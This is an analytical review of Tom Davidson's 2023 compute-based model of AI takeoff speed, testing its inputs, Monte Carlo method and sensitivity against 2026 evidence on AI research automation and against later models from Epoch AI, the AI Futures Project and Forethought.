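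Faster growth in the world's supply of chips would have the opposite effect. *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027 and the leading company's share by a factor of 1.5. Davidson's assumptions imply that the world's compute grows by a factor of 1.6 a year after wake-up. If the higher rate lasted through takeoff, the last three orders of magnitude in the toy calculation would take about five and a half years. However, the rate would have to last well beyond 2027, and Davidson's reasons for expecting slower growth apply to that later period.

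The boom has therefore probably brought forward the date at which takeoff starts by more than it has changed the length of takeoff.

### Where 2026 falls on the difficulty curve

Investment also accelerated earlier than the model predicts. In the model, it accelerates at wake-up, which takes a training run of about 5e30 effective FLOP with the best-guess inputs. Extending Epoch AI's trend from the 2e24 run of 2022 puts the largest run of late 2026 at roughly 5e26 to 1e27 physical FLOP. That is 3e27 effective FLOP if software efficiency has doubled every 2.5 years since 2020, or 3e29 if it has doubled every nine months. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what wake-up requires.

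The table compares this range with the thresholds for the wider economy under three sets of inputs. The middle row uses Kokotajlo's inputs, and the last row keeps Davidson's requirement but widens the gap.

| AGI requirement and gap | Automation begins | 20% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36, gap of 10,000 | 1e30 | 1e32 | 1e36 | 0% |
| 3e29, gap of 100 | 3e26 | 3e27 | 3e29 | 20% to 100% |
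| 1e36, gap of 10 million | 3e25 | 1e29 | 1e36 | 10% to 25% |

The first row is hard to reconcile with AI writing most of the code at leading companies. Programming is part of the wider economy, so the share of tasks that AI could readily automate must be above zero. The upper end of the second row is clearly wrong too, so either software has improved more slowly than the fastest estimate or AGI takes more than 3e29 FLOP.

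The best-guess inputs could still hold if AI systems think for longer when they run. If runtime compute can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute, automation might begin with training runs as small as 1e27 FLOP, although it is doubtful that the substitution works that well for most tasks.

Otherwise, the early arrival of useful AI means that AGI is easier to train than Davidson thought, or that the gap is wider, or both. Easier training shortens takeoff, but a gap three orders of magnitude wider would lengthen it by about three to four and a half years. Early progress therefore makes the 2043 median date look late, but it doesn't show that the three-year takeoff estimate is too long.

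### Automation inside AI companies

Kokotajlo's path contains the most specific predictions about this period, with AI automating 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026.

The closest real measurement comes from Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Davidson and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are among the paper's co-authors.

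The 26% and Kokotajlo's 32% are close but measure different things. A company's figure for completed work leaves out tasks that AI could readily do but doesn't yet, which makes it too low for this comparison. It may also include new work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If a team still did all of its original 100 tasks by hand and AI added 35 small ones, AI would be doing 26% of the work without having automated anything.

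The simulated share also rises more slowly, taking two years to go from 4% to 32%, while Anthropic's went from 1% to 26% in five months. Staff may have changed how they worked once AI passed a threshold of reliability. The rapid change in coding supports Davidson's view that AI companies adopt their own products quickly, at least for tasks they can check, but it provides little evidence about most other industries.

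The other companies' statements are harder to compare with the simulation. OpenAI and Google told Chan and colleagues' sources that staff use AI in almost all technical work. This shows how widely staff use AI but not how much human work it replaces. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in progress from automation, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

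This is compatible with Davidson's model, which predicts only a small effect at this stage. If AI does 12% of research tasks and people move to the remaining tasks, research goes at least 1.14 times as fast. At Anthropic's 26%, the minimum is 1.35 times, or 1.23 with a parallel research penalty of λ = 0.7. An increase of 14% would be hard to see in an index that also reflects changes in computing power and staff. The steady trend is evidence against the top of the model's range, where abundant AI labour would make research about 1.5 times as fast at 12% automation and 2.5 times at 26%.

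A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two accounts may be compatible. In the model, research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace of progress, so AI could do a lot of useful work without speeding up progress. The pace could also have changed between the measurement and the interview. But a measured index is better evidence than an executive's description, so the case for a speed-up at DeepMind remains weak.

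Chan and colleagues similarly judge that productivity gains across the industry haven't yet reached the level that would start an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Based on recent trends, they tentatively expect AI to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That is also Kokotajlo's date for runaway progress, though completing such projects wouldn't by itself produce it.

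### The untested stretch from 20% to 100%

Events since 2023 are enough to test the assumptions about spending and training compute, and to some extent early automation, but not yet the three-year estimate. Even the most favourable reading of Anthropic's figures puts AI near the start of that interval, and only in AI research. Davidson's median for research tasks alone is 4.3 years, so if research passed 20% automation in mid-2026, full automation would follow in late 2030 at the median. No company has published a comparable measurement for the wider economy, to which the three-year estimate applies.

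Extrapolating from Anthropic's two figures doesn't help much. A straight line through them reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which often describes the spread of a technology, passes 90% in January 2027. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the remaining tasks are much harder than the first quarter of them, which the effective FLOP gap is supposed to represent.

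The most useful evidence over the next few years would come from repeatedly testing AI systems on the same fixed set of research tasks and recording the compute used to train each one. If AI went from performing 25% of those tasks to 50% with less than one order of magnitude more effective compute, a gap of four orders of magnitude or less would look plausible. If that step took three orders of magnitude, the gap would almost certainly be wider than Davidson assumed. The model also predicts that research goes at least twice as fast at 50% automation, or about 1.6 times as fast with λ = 0.7, and a company that tracks its own progress would almost certainly notice a change of that size.

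## Testing how far the three-year estimate depends on its inputs

Events up to 2026 can't confirm or rule out a three-year takeoff, so the estimate still depends on the inputs Davidson chose and how he combined them. Combining them at their best-guess values gives a five-year takeoff, and only the Monte Carlo analysis gives the three-year median.

### How the analysis draws its inputs

Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations, each with its own set of inputs. Davidson had given almost every input a conservative value (slower takeoff), a best guess and an aggressive value (faster takeoff). According to Open Philanthropy's summary, half of the sampled values fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each range, the sampled values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between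 2 and 4.

For example, the returns to software research have a best guess of 1.25 and a range of 0.8 to 5. Under this rule, a quarter of the draws fall below 1 and a quarter above 2.5, the value Kokotajlo preferred. The best guess is still the median, but the range is much wider on the fast side, and the geometric average of the draws is about 1.6. If several inputs have lopsided ranges like this, the median result can differ from the best-guess result even though each input's median is its best guess.

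Each draw must fall within its input's range, so none of the 10,000 runs includes returns of 0.7. Davidson's own method gives that value if research input grew as fast as it did in language processing.

The analysis treats the AGI training requirement differently, drawing it from Cotra's distribution for "transformative AI", a slightly easier target than AGI, and applying the same tenfold increase as in Davidson's best guess. Davidson also cut from 10% to 4% the probability that training takes more compute than evolution did.

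Davidson set the correlations between inputs by hand. The strong correlations are between growth rates of investment in different areas, so a run with fast growth in software research investment usually has fast growth in hardware research investment too. A low training requirement is moderately correlated with a narrow effective FLOP gap. It is also moderately correlated with fast investment growth, because spending can rise fastest from a low base.

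Correlations like these widen the range of results. If the speed of progress is the sum of three equally uncertain growth rates, it is about 1.7 times as uncertain when they vary together as when they vary independently. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which makes extreme takeoffs too common, but the hard limits on each input's range have the opposite effect.

With 10,000 runs, chance alone would move the median by only about a month in either direction, but the input ranges could still be wrong.

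The results also leave out runs in which AI can't do everything by 2100. These make up 10% to 20% of the total, and they would usually have long takeoffs because AGI is hard to build in them. If all of them had longer takeoffs than the median, including them would raise the median from 2.9 years to between 3.4 and 4.2, judging by the published percentiles.

### How rejecting draws narrows the gap

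Some combinations of inputs imply that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research when the simulation starts. The analysis rejects these combinations, keeping the training requirement and redrawing the other inputs. This step lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

This is because the code for the difficulty curve puts the threshold for 1% of tasks below the AGI requirement by about 1.47 times the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. That threshold had to be higher than the largest training run of 2022, about 3e24 FLOP, which limits how large the gap can be. Today the same curve also sets a minimum gap, because AI has clearly begun to automate some tasks. The last column uses the range of 3e27 to 3e29 effective FLOP for the largest run of late 2026.

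| AGI requirement | Widest gap that passes the 1% check | Narrowest gap with any automation by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 3.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 1e31 | 4.4 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 1e33 | 5.8 | 2.3 to 3.7 |
| 1e36 | 7.8 | 4.3 to 5.7 |
| 1e39 | 9.9 | 6.3 to 7.7 |

Davidson considered gaps of up to about eight orders of magnitude, so the check rejects almost nothing at a requirement of 1e36. At 1e30, it rejects even his best guess of four orders of magnitude. The check therefore removes wide gaps mainly from runs in which the compute requirement for AGI is low.

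Keeping the requirement fixed makes this effect stronger. For example, if the requirement is either 1e30 or 1e36 and the gap is either two or five orders of magnitude, with all four combinations equally likely, the check rules out only 1e30 with a gap of five. Under Davidson's rule, half of the runs still have a requirement of 1e30, but all of those now have the narrow gap, which raises the narrow gap's share of all runs to 75%. If the analysis redrew both inputs, the three remaining combinations would be equally likely, and the narrow gap would appear in 67% of runs. The share of runs with the easier requirement of 1e30 would also fall, from 50% to 33%.

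Davidson kept the requirement because Cotra had already adjusted its distribution to reflect that transformative AI didn't seem close, and he didn't want to count the same evidence twice. This reason is fair but covers only part of the evidence, because Cotra's adjustment concerned how far away transformative AI was, while the check also uses the absence of much weaker systems. In his own case for a slow takeoff, Davidson mentions the alternative of treating a wide gap as evidence that AGI is hard to train.

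Someone repeating the analysis now would also have to reject draws that imply too little automation. Davidson's best-guess pair, 1e36 and a gap of four, narrowly fails that test unless longer thinking at runtime makes up the difference. The remaining draws would have easier AGI or wider gaps. These change takeoff in opposite directions, and only new simulations could show which effect is larger.

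### Which inputs matter most

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the others fixed. The table lists them in order of their effect on takeoff speed. The last column indicates the size of each effect using other results and rough calculations, rather than the swing he measured.

| Rank | Input | Indication of its effect |
|---|---|---|
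| 1 | AGI training requirement | Median of 1.7 years instead of 2.9 if the median requirement is about 1e31 |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | About 1 to 1.5 years per order of magnitude |
| 3 | Parallel research penalty | About 5 years at λ = 1 and 7 at λ = 0.5 |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Higher returns shorten takeoff |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | About one year off the median |
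| 6 | Substitution between research tasks | Changes only the gain from abundant AI labour |
| 7 | Cap on exchanging training for runtime compute | Between almost nothing and two years |

An input can rank high because the simulation responds strongly to it or because Davidson was very unsure of its value. The training requirement ranks first partly because his range for it is very wide. If a reader is confident that training AGI takes between 1e30 and 1e32 FLOP, varying that input would change the estimate less, and the parallel penalty might matter more.

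The ranking also covers only the simulation's numerical inputs. It leaves out the rule that sets the early part of the difficulty curve, delays in using new systems, and the possibility of a sudden advance in algorithms. When one critic rewrote that curve and kept the inputs the same, takeoff in one scenario lengthened from 8.6 years to 11, an effect that randomly sampling the inputs would not have revealed.

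### The rerun with easier AGI

Since many people thought 1e36 was too high, Davidson repeated the whole analysis with a distribution whose median was about 1e31.

| Takeoff length in years | 10th | 20th | 50th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, main analysis | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Whole economy, easier AGI | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| AI research tasks, main analysis | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
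| AI research tasks, easier AGI | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 9.1 |

Making AGI 100,000 times easier to train cuts the median takeoff time for the whole economy by about 40% and halves the longest takeoffs. For AI research tasks, the median falls by only 14% and the shortest takeoffs hardly change. The disputed training requirement therefore matters less for estimating how long AI companies will take to automate their own research, but lowering it moves the median year of full automation from 2043 to late 2033.

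In January 2023, Davidson also gave his personal odds for this case. With a median requirement of 1e31, he would put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 40%, up from 25%, and the chance of one shorter than three years at 70%, up from 50%. He would still give a 10% chance to a takeoff longer than ten years.

### Changing one input at a time

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the external reviewer points out that an input's effect can depend on the values of the other inputs. Ranking inputs by effects measured only with the others at their defaults may therefore mislead.

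In Davidson's toy calculation, a one-off gain from chip share covers the first order of magnitude of the gap, and the time needed to cross the rest is proportional to its size. The table compares his speed of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year with the 0.67 that would apply if software efficiency doubled every nine months.

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Takeoff at 0.4 a year | Takeoff at 0.67 a year | Difference |
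|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 4.5 years | 3 years |
| 7 | 15 years | 9 years | 6 years |

The estimated effect of software progress is three years at the default gap of four, one year at a gap of two, and six years at a gap of seven. An analyst who tests only the default would miss this variation. The tradeoff between training and runtime compute also depends on other inputs. It matters a lot at a requirement of 1e36, when there are spare chips, and hardly at all at 1e31.

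The reviewer suggested measuring the average effect of each input over all the values the others might take, then doing the same for pairs of inputs. Testing pairs would detect the pattern in the table above, where slow software progress and a wide gap together lengthen takeoff by more than the sum of their separate effects. The 16 main inputs form 120 pairs, which is a manageable number.

He also asked for the correlation between each input and the length of takeoff across all the Monte Carlo runs. This differs from the averaged effect because the other inputs vary along with the one being studied. In Davidson's runs, a low training requirement tends to come with fast investment growth, so the correlation for the requirement would include some of the effect of investment. It would measure how much someone could learn about takeoff by finding out the requirement, while the averaged effect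 would measure the effect of changing only the requirement.

The published ranking still holds the other inputs fixed, and one blogger's experiments on the interactive site suggest that it misses their combined effects. Changing either the parallel penalty or the substitution parameter far enough stopped the runaway growth at the end of the simulation. Setting every input to its conservative value also stopped the growth, which didn't return when the blogger restored those two to their best guesses. Some combination of the other inputs was enough to prevent it, although most of them had little effect individually.

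### Whether a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner

In his January post, Davidson drew general lessons from the simulation that he thought people could accept even if they rejected its focus on compute. One was that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes earlier, because a wider gap lets weaker AI arrive sooner and help with the research.

In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson writes that delaying AGI until after 2060 probably requires a high training requirement and a narrow gap, so that the world gets little help from AI until shortly before AGI arrives. He calls this a bit oversimplified, since research might also yield poor returns, or AI might transform the economy without being much use in research.

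The reasoning works only if takeoff is slow because the gap is wide. Most other causes of a slow takeoff, such as slow software progress, slow investment growth or a heavy penalty for parallel research, also delay AGI even if the training requirement stays the same. The lesson should therefore refer to "a wider gap" instead of "a slower takeoff".

The critic who rewrote the difficulty curve argued that even a wider gap may come with later AGI. In the critic's example of large barriers to automation, a single discovery leads someone to widen the gap from 1e4 to 1e7, lower ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and turn off the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. The lower ρ means that AI labour is a worse substitute for the people doing the remaining research tasks. Takeoff is then slower and AGI comes later, even though the training requirement stays at 1e36.

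The counterexample seems to need all of these changes. Three more orders of magnitude add roughly 3 to 4.5 years to takeoff. At Davidson's rate, every two years added to takeoff bring AGI forward by three years, so the wider gap alone would bring it forward by perhaps 4.5 to 7 years. Removing the exchange delays AGI by about five years. The change in ρ then has to make the net effect a delay, and with a milder version of the same discovery, AGI could arrive earlier than before.

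The critic concluded that Davidson's claim requires the causes of slower takeoff to be roughly independent of the causes of later AGI, and that Davidson never argued that they were. But the claim can hold even if some causes are shared, as long as their effect on the date of AGI is smaller than the direct effect of having useful AI earlier. The critic is still right that someone has to argue for this condition, and that moving one slider can't show that it holds.

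The correlations the reviewer requested would help here. Among runs with similar training requirements, one could check whether those with longer takeoffs reach AGI earlier or later. The answer would still depend on the correlations Davidson set between inputs, and those he lists as most important don't link the gap to the substitution parameter. If the critic is right that barriers to automation affect both, the existing runs contain too few worlds like the one in the counterexample.

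### Whether takeoff can last more than ten years

Davidson's other general claim was that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. AI is already improving quickly, he argued, and will probably improve faster once it can do 20% of cognitive tasks. If ten years at that pace isn't enough to reach 100%, the last tasks must be far harder than the first. In early 2023 AI also seemed a long way from 20%, with an economic impact of less than $100 billion a year. So a takeoff of more than ten years would mean AGI was very far from the systems of the time. When he varied the inputs, he found it hard to get a takeoff that long with a requirement below 1e38.

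His other figures allow a rough check of that number. He expected the effective compute in the largest training run to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. The table shows the AGI requirement that a ten-year takeoff would imply at two growth rates and for different positions of the 20% mark.

| Growth per year | 20% mark at 3e27 | 20% mark at 3e29 | 20% mark at 1e32 |
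|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 3e34 | 3e36 | 1e39 |
| Tenfold | 3e37 | 3e39 | 1e42 |

The claim holds easily in the right-hand column, which uses Davidson's best guess for the 20% mark. The other two columns place the mark at the low and high estimates for the largest training run of late 2026. If AI is now close to automating 20% of tasks, fivefold annual growth for ten years would lead to a requirement near or below Davidson's best guess of 1e36, which he didn't regard as extreme. The claim was more persuasive in 2023, when the first of the two distances looked long.

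A ten-year takeoff isn't especially rare in the simulation either. Takeoff lasts more than ten years in about 14% of the main runs, compared with about 4% in the rerun with easier AGI, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. This fits Davidson's claim that takeoff tends to be longer if AGI is harder to develop.

Some historical evidence also points to a slower takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological trends, found that computers took decades to go from beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. In his case for a slow takeoff, Davidson accepts that this should make people sceptical of any method that predicts AI will cross the human range in most valuable work within ten years. He suggests that the two might be reconciled because investment in game-playing programs grew more slowly and the programs didn't help to write their successors.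 He also suggests that the range among professional players, the relevant comparison for paid work, is much narrower than the range among all players. *Takeoff speeds report* leaves the conflict for further research.

The critic's scenario of scarce data and retreating investors would also give a long takeoff, even if AGI weren't hard to build. Davidson's simulation can't represent either cause, so anyone who already found the scenario plausible has no reason to abandon it after seeing his results. Davidson pointed out that many people haven't thought through specific scenarios. The critic replied that such people are at greater risk of adopting the model's assumptions without noticing.

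The critic also suspected that the argument was circular. If the claims about fast progress come from the simulation, they can't support it, and if they come from elsewhere, Davidson should say where. This is the weaker part of the critique, because Davidson's post cites measurements showing that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms had doubled every 10 to 16 months and that hardware FLOP per dollar had doubled every two and a half years. His figure for AI revenue is also independent of the simulation. The step without independent support is the assumption that progress at this speed keeps producing new abilities all the way from 20% to 100%.

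### What a model needs before it counts as evidence

These examples rest on a general argument about models. A simulation shows what follows from its inputs and equations, but treating the result as evidence about the world also requires reasons to think that real causes combine roughly as the equations describe. The critic calls these reasons bridging premises and thinks Davidson argued at length for his input values but hardly at all for the premises.

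The critic wanted a list of conditions to check before using Davidson's simulation, and gave the Prisoner's Dilemma as a comparison. This is a standard game theory model of two people who each gain by betraying the other. Before using it, one checks that there are at least two parties who want different things and are more or less rational. If these conditions don't hold, one uses another method.

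Without such a list, the critic argued, it is too early to discuss whether the estimate is biased upwards or downwards. Davidson's adjustments for practical delays and sudden jumps improve the estimate only if the simulation is roughly right to begin with. Suppose someone predicts how many meals a person will eat next week by multiplying the person's number of children by a random number up to 10,000. Adding that the result will be too low if the person is hungrier than usual would not improve the prediction.

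The comparison is harsh, as the critic admits. Davidson fitted the hardware and software equations to past data, though the data wasn't very good, and nobody did that for the meals. In the summary, he also lists many of the conditions the critic asks for as assumptions and limitations, but he doesn't say how badly a condition has to fail before a reader should stop using the result.

Every forecast, formal or informal, faces the same demand. Extending a trend line assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue, and intuition rests on assumptions that are harder to inspect. The argument is therefore no reason to prefer another method to Davidson's. It is weaker against models that people have tested repeatedly, such as those for weather, because a good record is a reason to trust the equations. Davidson's simulation had no record in 2023, and no event since then has tested the interval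 from 20% to 100%.

Stronger conclusions also need more support. The claim that takeoff takes five years with a given set of inputs requires only correct code. The simulation can also show that some beliefs are inconsistent with each other, for example that AGI is easy to train, that the gap is very wide and that AI in 2022 could do almost nothing. Showing this requires agreement on the difficulty curve but not on the economics. A three-year forecast requires the whole structure to be roughly right, and a general law linking takeoff speed to the date of AGI requires it to be right across many different futures. The critic's argument does the most damage to such general laws, and it also weakens the forecast but doesn't offer another number.

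The reviewer held a similar view of the whole project but judged it more favourably. He compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and expected reality to differ substantially from the simulation. He still considered the report close to the best this kind of analysis could achieve, because it gave people a baseline to criticise and compare with events.

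### How the headline spread

The critic wrote partly because the report was likely to be influential. Few people check a report of more than 200 pages with a complicated simulation attached, so readers may start from its headline figures and adjust too little. When they disagree later, they then argue about which numbers to enter and overlook the model's structure.

Kokotajlo urged readers to go through the five or ten most important inputs, change the ones they disagreed with and see what happened. This is a good way to learn how the simulation behaves, but it leaves the equations unchanged. In a later discussion of how much compute transformative AI would need, a commenter used for comparison the site's rerun of the model that assumed AGI would be easier to achieve.

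The blogger who experimented with the interactive site introduced the three-year figure to a wide audience in June 2023. He suspected that forecasts of when AGI will arrive tend to match what people already believe, because forecasters keep adjusting their inputs until the answer looks sensible. He was less suspicious of the takeoff estimate, since there was no accepted figure for it to match. That counts in Davidson's favour, but it also left readers with no other figure to compare with the three years, so they were more likely to anchor on it.

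Retellings of the model's result can change the question it answers. Liu and Writer presented an animated video about the model by Rational Animations. In their introduction, they accurately describe Davidson's two questions as how long it will be until AI automates all human cognitive labour and how fast the change will happen. But the script opens with the question of how long it will be until AI can take over the world. Davidson believes that AI able to do all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity, but in his summary he lists when unaligned AI could kill everyone among the things the framework can't predict.

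## Comparing the result with models built since

Other researchers have since replaced some of Davidson's equations rather than only changing his inputs. If takeoff is still short with the new equations, the three-year estimate depends less on the ones they replaced. Few of the later models measure the time between AI being able to do 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, so their results can rarely be compared directly with his.

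### Letting expected returns set investment

Davidson chose investment growth rates by hand. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, a hypothetical planner divides world output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital. The planner maximises the value of consumption over time, so investment in AI rises when the expected benefits of automation justify it. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive, such as building many chip factories at once.

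Much of the rest of the newer model resembles the 2023 model. In both, training and runtime compute determine how many tasks AI can do, hardware and software research have diminishing returns, and the list of tasks is fixed. Neither model has a separate input for data.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that *GATE* gives AGI in 2034 with median inputs, while the 2023 model originally forecast 2040. Full automation therefore doesn't depend on Davidson's hand-set growth rates. But the two models also differ in other inputs, so the whole six-year difference can't be attributed to the new investment rule, and an earlier AGI date doesn't necessarily mean a shorter takeoff.

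Unlike real investors, the planner also by default foresees the results of its spending perfectly. Users can make it uncertain about how hard automation is, or have it ignore some of the wider benefits of research. Both changes tend to reduce investment.

Another setting lets users choose whether displaced workers move to other tasks immediately, as Davidson assumes, or leave the labour force permanently. Comparing the two cases would show how much of the acceleration comes from workers changing tasks, which Davidson's model can't show directly.

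Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that its modellers had expected explosive growth, because AI labour can accumulate much faster than human labour, but were surprised by how quickly it began and how robust it was. They concluded that Baumol effects are overrated.

This is only weak support for Davidson's view of bottlenecks, because the two models assume similar ones. Tadepalli gives the elasticity of substitution between tasks in *GATE* as 0.61, compared with Davidson's 0.67. With the lower elasticity, automating half of all tasks can multiply output by at most 5.9 instead of 8. Tadepalli notes that calibrated models of this kind take their elasticities from economy-wide estimates of how capital and labour substitute for each other. If those estimates are a poor guide to research tasks, both models are wrong in the same direction.

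Greenblatt thought that *GATE* handled the step from AI earnings to new chip factories better than earlier models did. But when he ran it, even the 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median takeoff. He thought the model effectively left out AI that works faster or better than people, and he couldn't tell which inputs accounted for the difference. His objection matters most after AGI, but it could also apply earlier, because AI could become superhuman at some research tasks well before it can do all of them.

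### Coding and research taste

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo, departs further from the 2023 model. It still combines training compute with software efficiency and still assumes that ideas get harder to find. But it drops both the brain-based training requirement and the division of AI research into shares of automated tasks.

The modellers dropped the brain comparison because they thought that by 2025 there was better evidence about how much effective compute AGI needs. They extrapolate the length of coding task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The modellers then guess what length would correspond to replacing a project's entire coding staff, a milestone they call the Automated Coder.

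After that milestone, they track research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. They expect it to be the main driver of any software-only acceleration, because even a project with unlimited coders has limited computing power for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each one. Takeoff is fastest when taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even without more chips or better coding.

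Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, published the odds from his own inputs and then adjusted them for what the model leaves out.

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model output | Lifland's adjusted odds |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

This interval starts and ends at different points from Davidson's. The Automated Coder probably arrives after AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, because it can do all coding, which is a large part of AI research. Superintelligence comes after AGI, and the AI Futures Project defines it as AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. Davidson guessed that AI far beyond human ability would follow AGI within a year, so his estimate from the 20% mark to superintelligence would be about four years.

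Lifland's unadjusted results give a median takeoff of more than three years, measured from what is probably a later start than Davidson's. That looks about as long as Davidson's estimate, or somewhat longer. Lifland raised the odds of a takeoff within three years mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson includes in some form. A short takeoff therefore still appears when the model uses research taste instead of task shares, but less clearly when software is the only source of acceleration.

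The same modellers now expect full coding automation three to five years later than in their previous model. They attribute most of the difference to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, not to new data. In particular, they now expect a smaller speed-up before full automation. In Davidson's model, this early speed-up shortens takeoff from 12 years to five, so a similar correction there could lengthen takeoff considerably.

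Kokotajlo considers the new model the best available account of AI research automation, but he trusts its takeoff forecasts less than its timeline forecasts. The AI Futures Project reports that the 2023 model, updated with faster growth in compute and algorithms, gives median AGI dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This update corrects the forecast of when AGI arrives but doesn't settle how long takeoff lasts.

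### The pace after AI research is automated

Davidson's later work has focused on what happens once AI can do all AI research. His 2025 Forethought paper with Thomas Houlden, on a software intelligence explosion, keeps the semi-endogenous equation from the 2023 model but removes growth in hardware and spending.

According to Tadepalli, their central estimate of the returns to software research is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on data from computer vision. The central value is just above their threshold of 1 for acceleration, and a further formula gives the strength of that acceleration:

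pace of software progress ∝ (software efficiency)^(λ × (1 − 1/r))

If there is no penalty for parallel research (λ = 1), the exponent is one sixth at *r* = 1.2. Software then has to become a million times more efficient before progress is ten times as fast as it was at full automation. At *r* = 3.6, a 24-fold improvement is enough. At *r* = 0.4, progress slows down from the start. A lower λ makes the acceleration weaker.

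At the central estimate, the size of the explosion therefore depends heavily on how much room for improvement remains. Davidson estimated that room by asking people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In reply to a reader, he agreed that this input was far more uncertain than the range in his Monte Carlo analysis implied, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

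Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite returns of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed it. They say the evidence on computing power for experiments is mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

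These results are relevant to Davidson's guess about the year after AGI, but they provide little evidence about the three years before AGI, when people still do part of the research.

### A condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds hardware and the economy back into the model. Better technology in one field can raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

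A simplified case shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all software research and a share *h* of hardware research, and AI labour grows with software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending on chips. Suppose also that 1% more AI labour raises world output by *e*%, and that chip spending rises in step with output. If research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, growth is explosive when:

λ × (software r + h × hardware r)/(1 − e) > 1

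The table applies this to Davidson's 2023 returns of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, with λ = 0.7. Both returns are higher in the last column so that the lower λ still fits past progress.

| Feedback included | Returns left unchanged | Returns refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Plus 5% of hardware research | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| Plus an economic loop with *e* = 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.59 |

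With unchanged returns, software progress would fade without hardware automation, but automating 5% of hardware research is enough to make it accelerate. The dispute over whether software returns are slightly above or below 1 therefore matters less once hardware research is partly automated too.

The Cobb-Douglas formula favours this result because it puts no ceiling on what AI labour can contribute. If tasks are complements, automating 5% of hardware research contributes less and less as AI labour becomes abundant, because people still have to do the other 95%, so the automated share has to keep rising to sustain the acceleration. This fits the paper's qualification that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

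In their own simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Within six years, growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier three-year takeoff, because the six years start when AI already does all software research and end at a mathematical limit that no real economy would reach.

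### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli distinguishes AI's capability (which tasks it can do) from its efficiency (how much work it does per unit of compute). With chips and human researchers held fixed, a software-only explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone don't suffice, because the tasks that people still do hold back progress.

The test divides the growth rates of efficiency and capability by the growth rate of research input, with an adjustment for substitution between tasks. Efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and research input at 0.86, which gives returns of 1.07. The returns for capability are 3.45. Both have to exceed 1, and they do in 49% of Monte Carlo draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

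In Tadepalli's model, uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, and uncertainty about the elasticity between tasks for only 2%. Davidson also ranks software returns above substitution. But Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 2% doesn't cover the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

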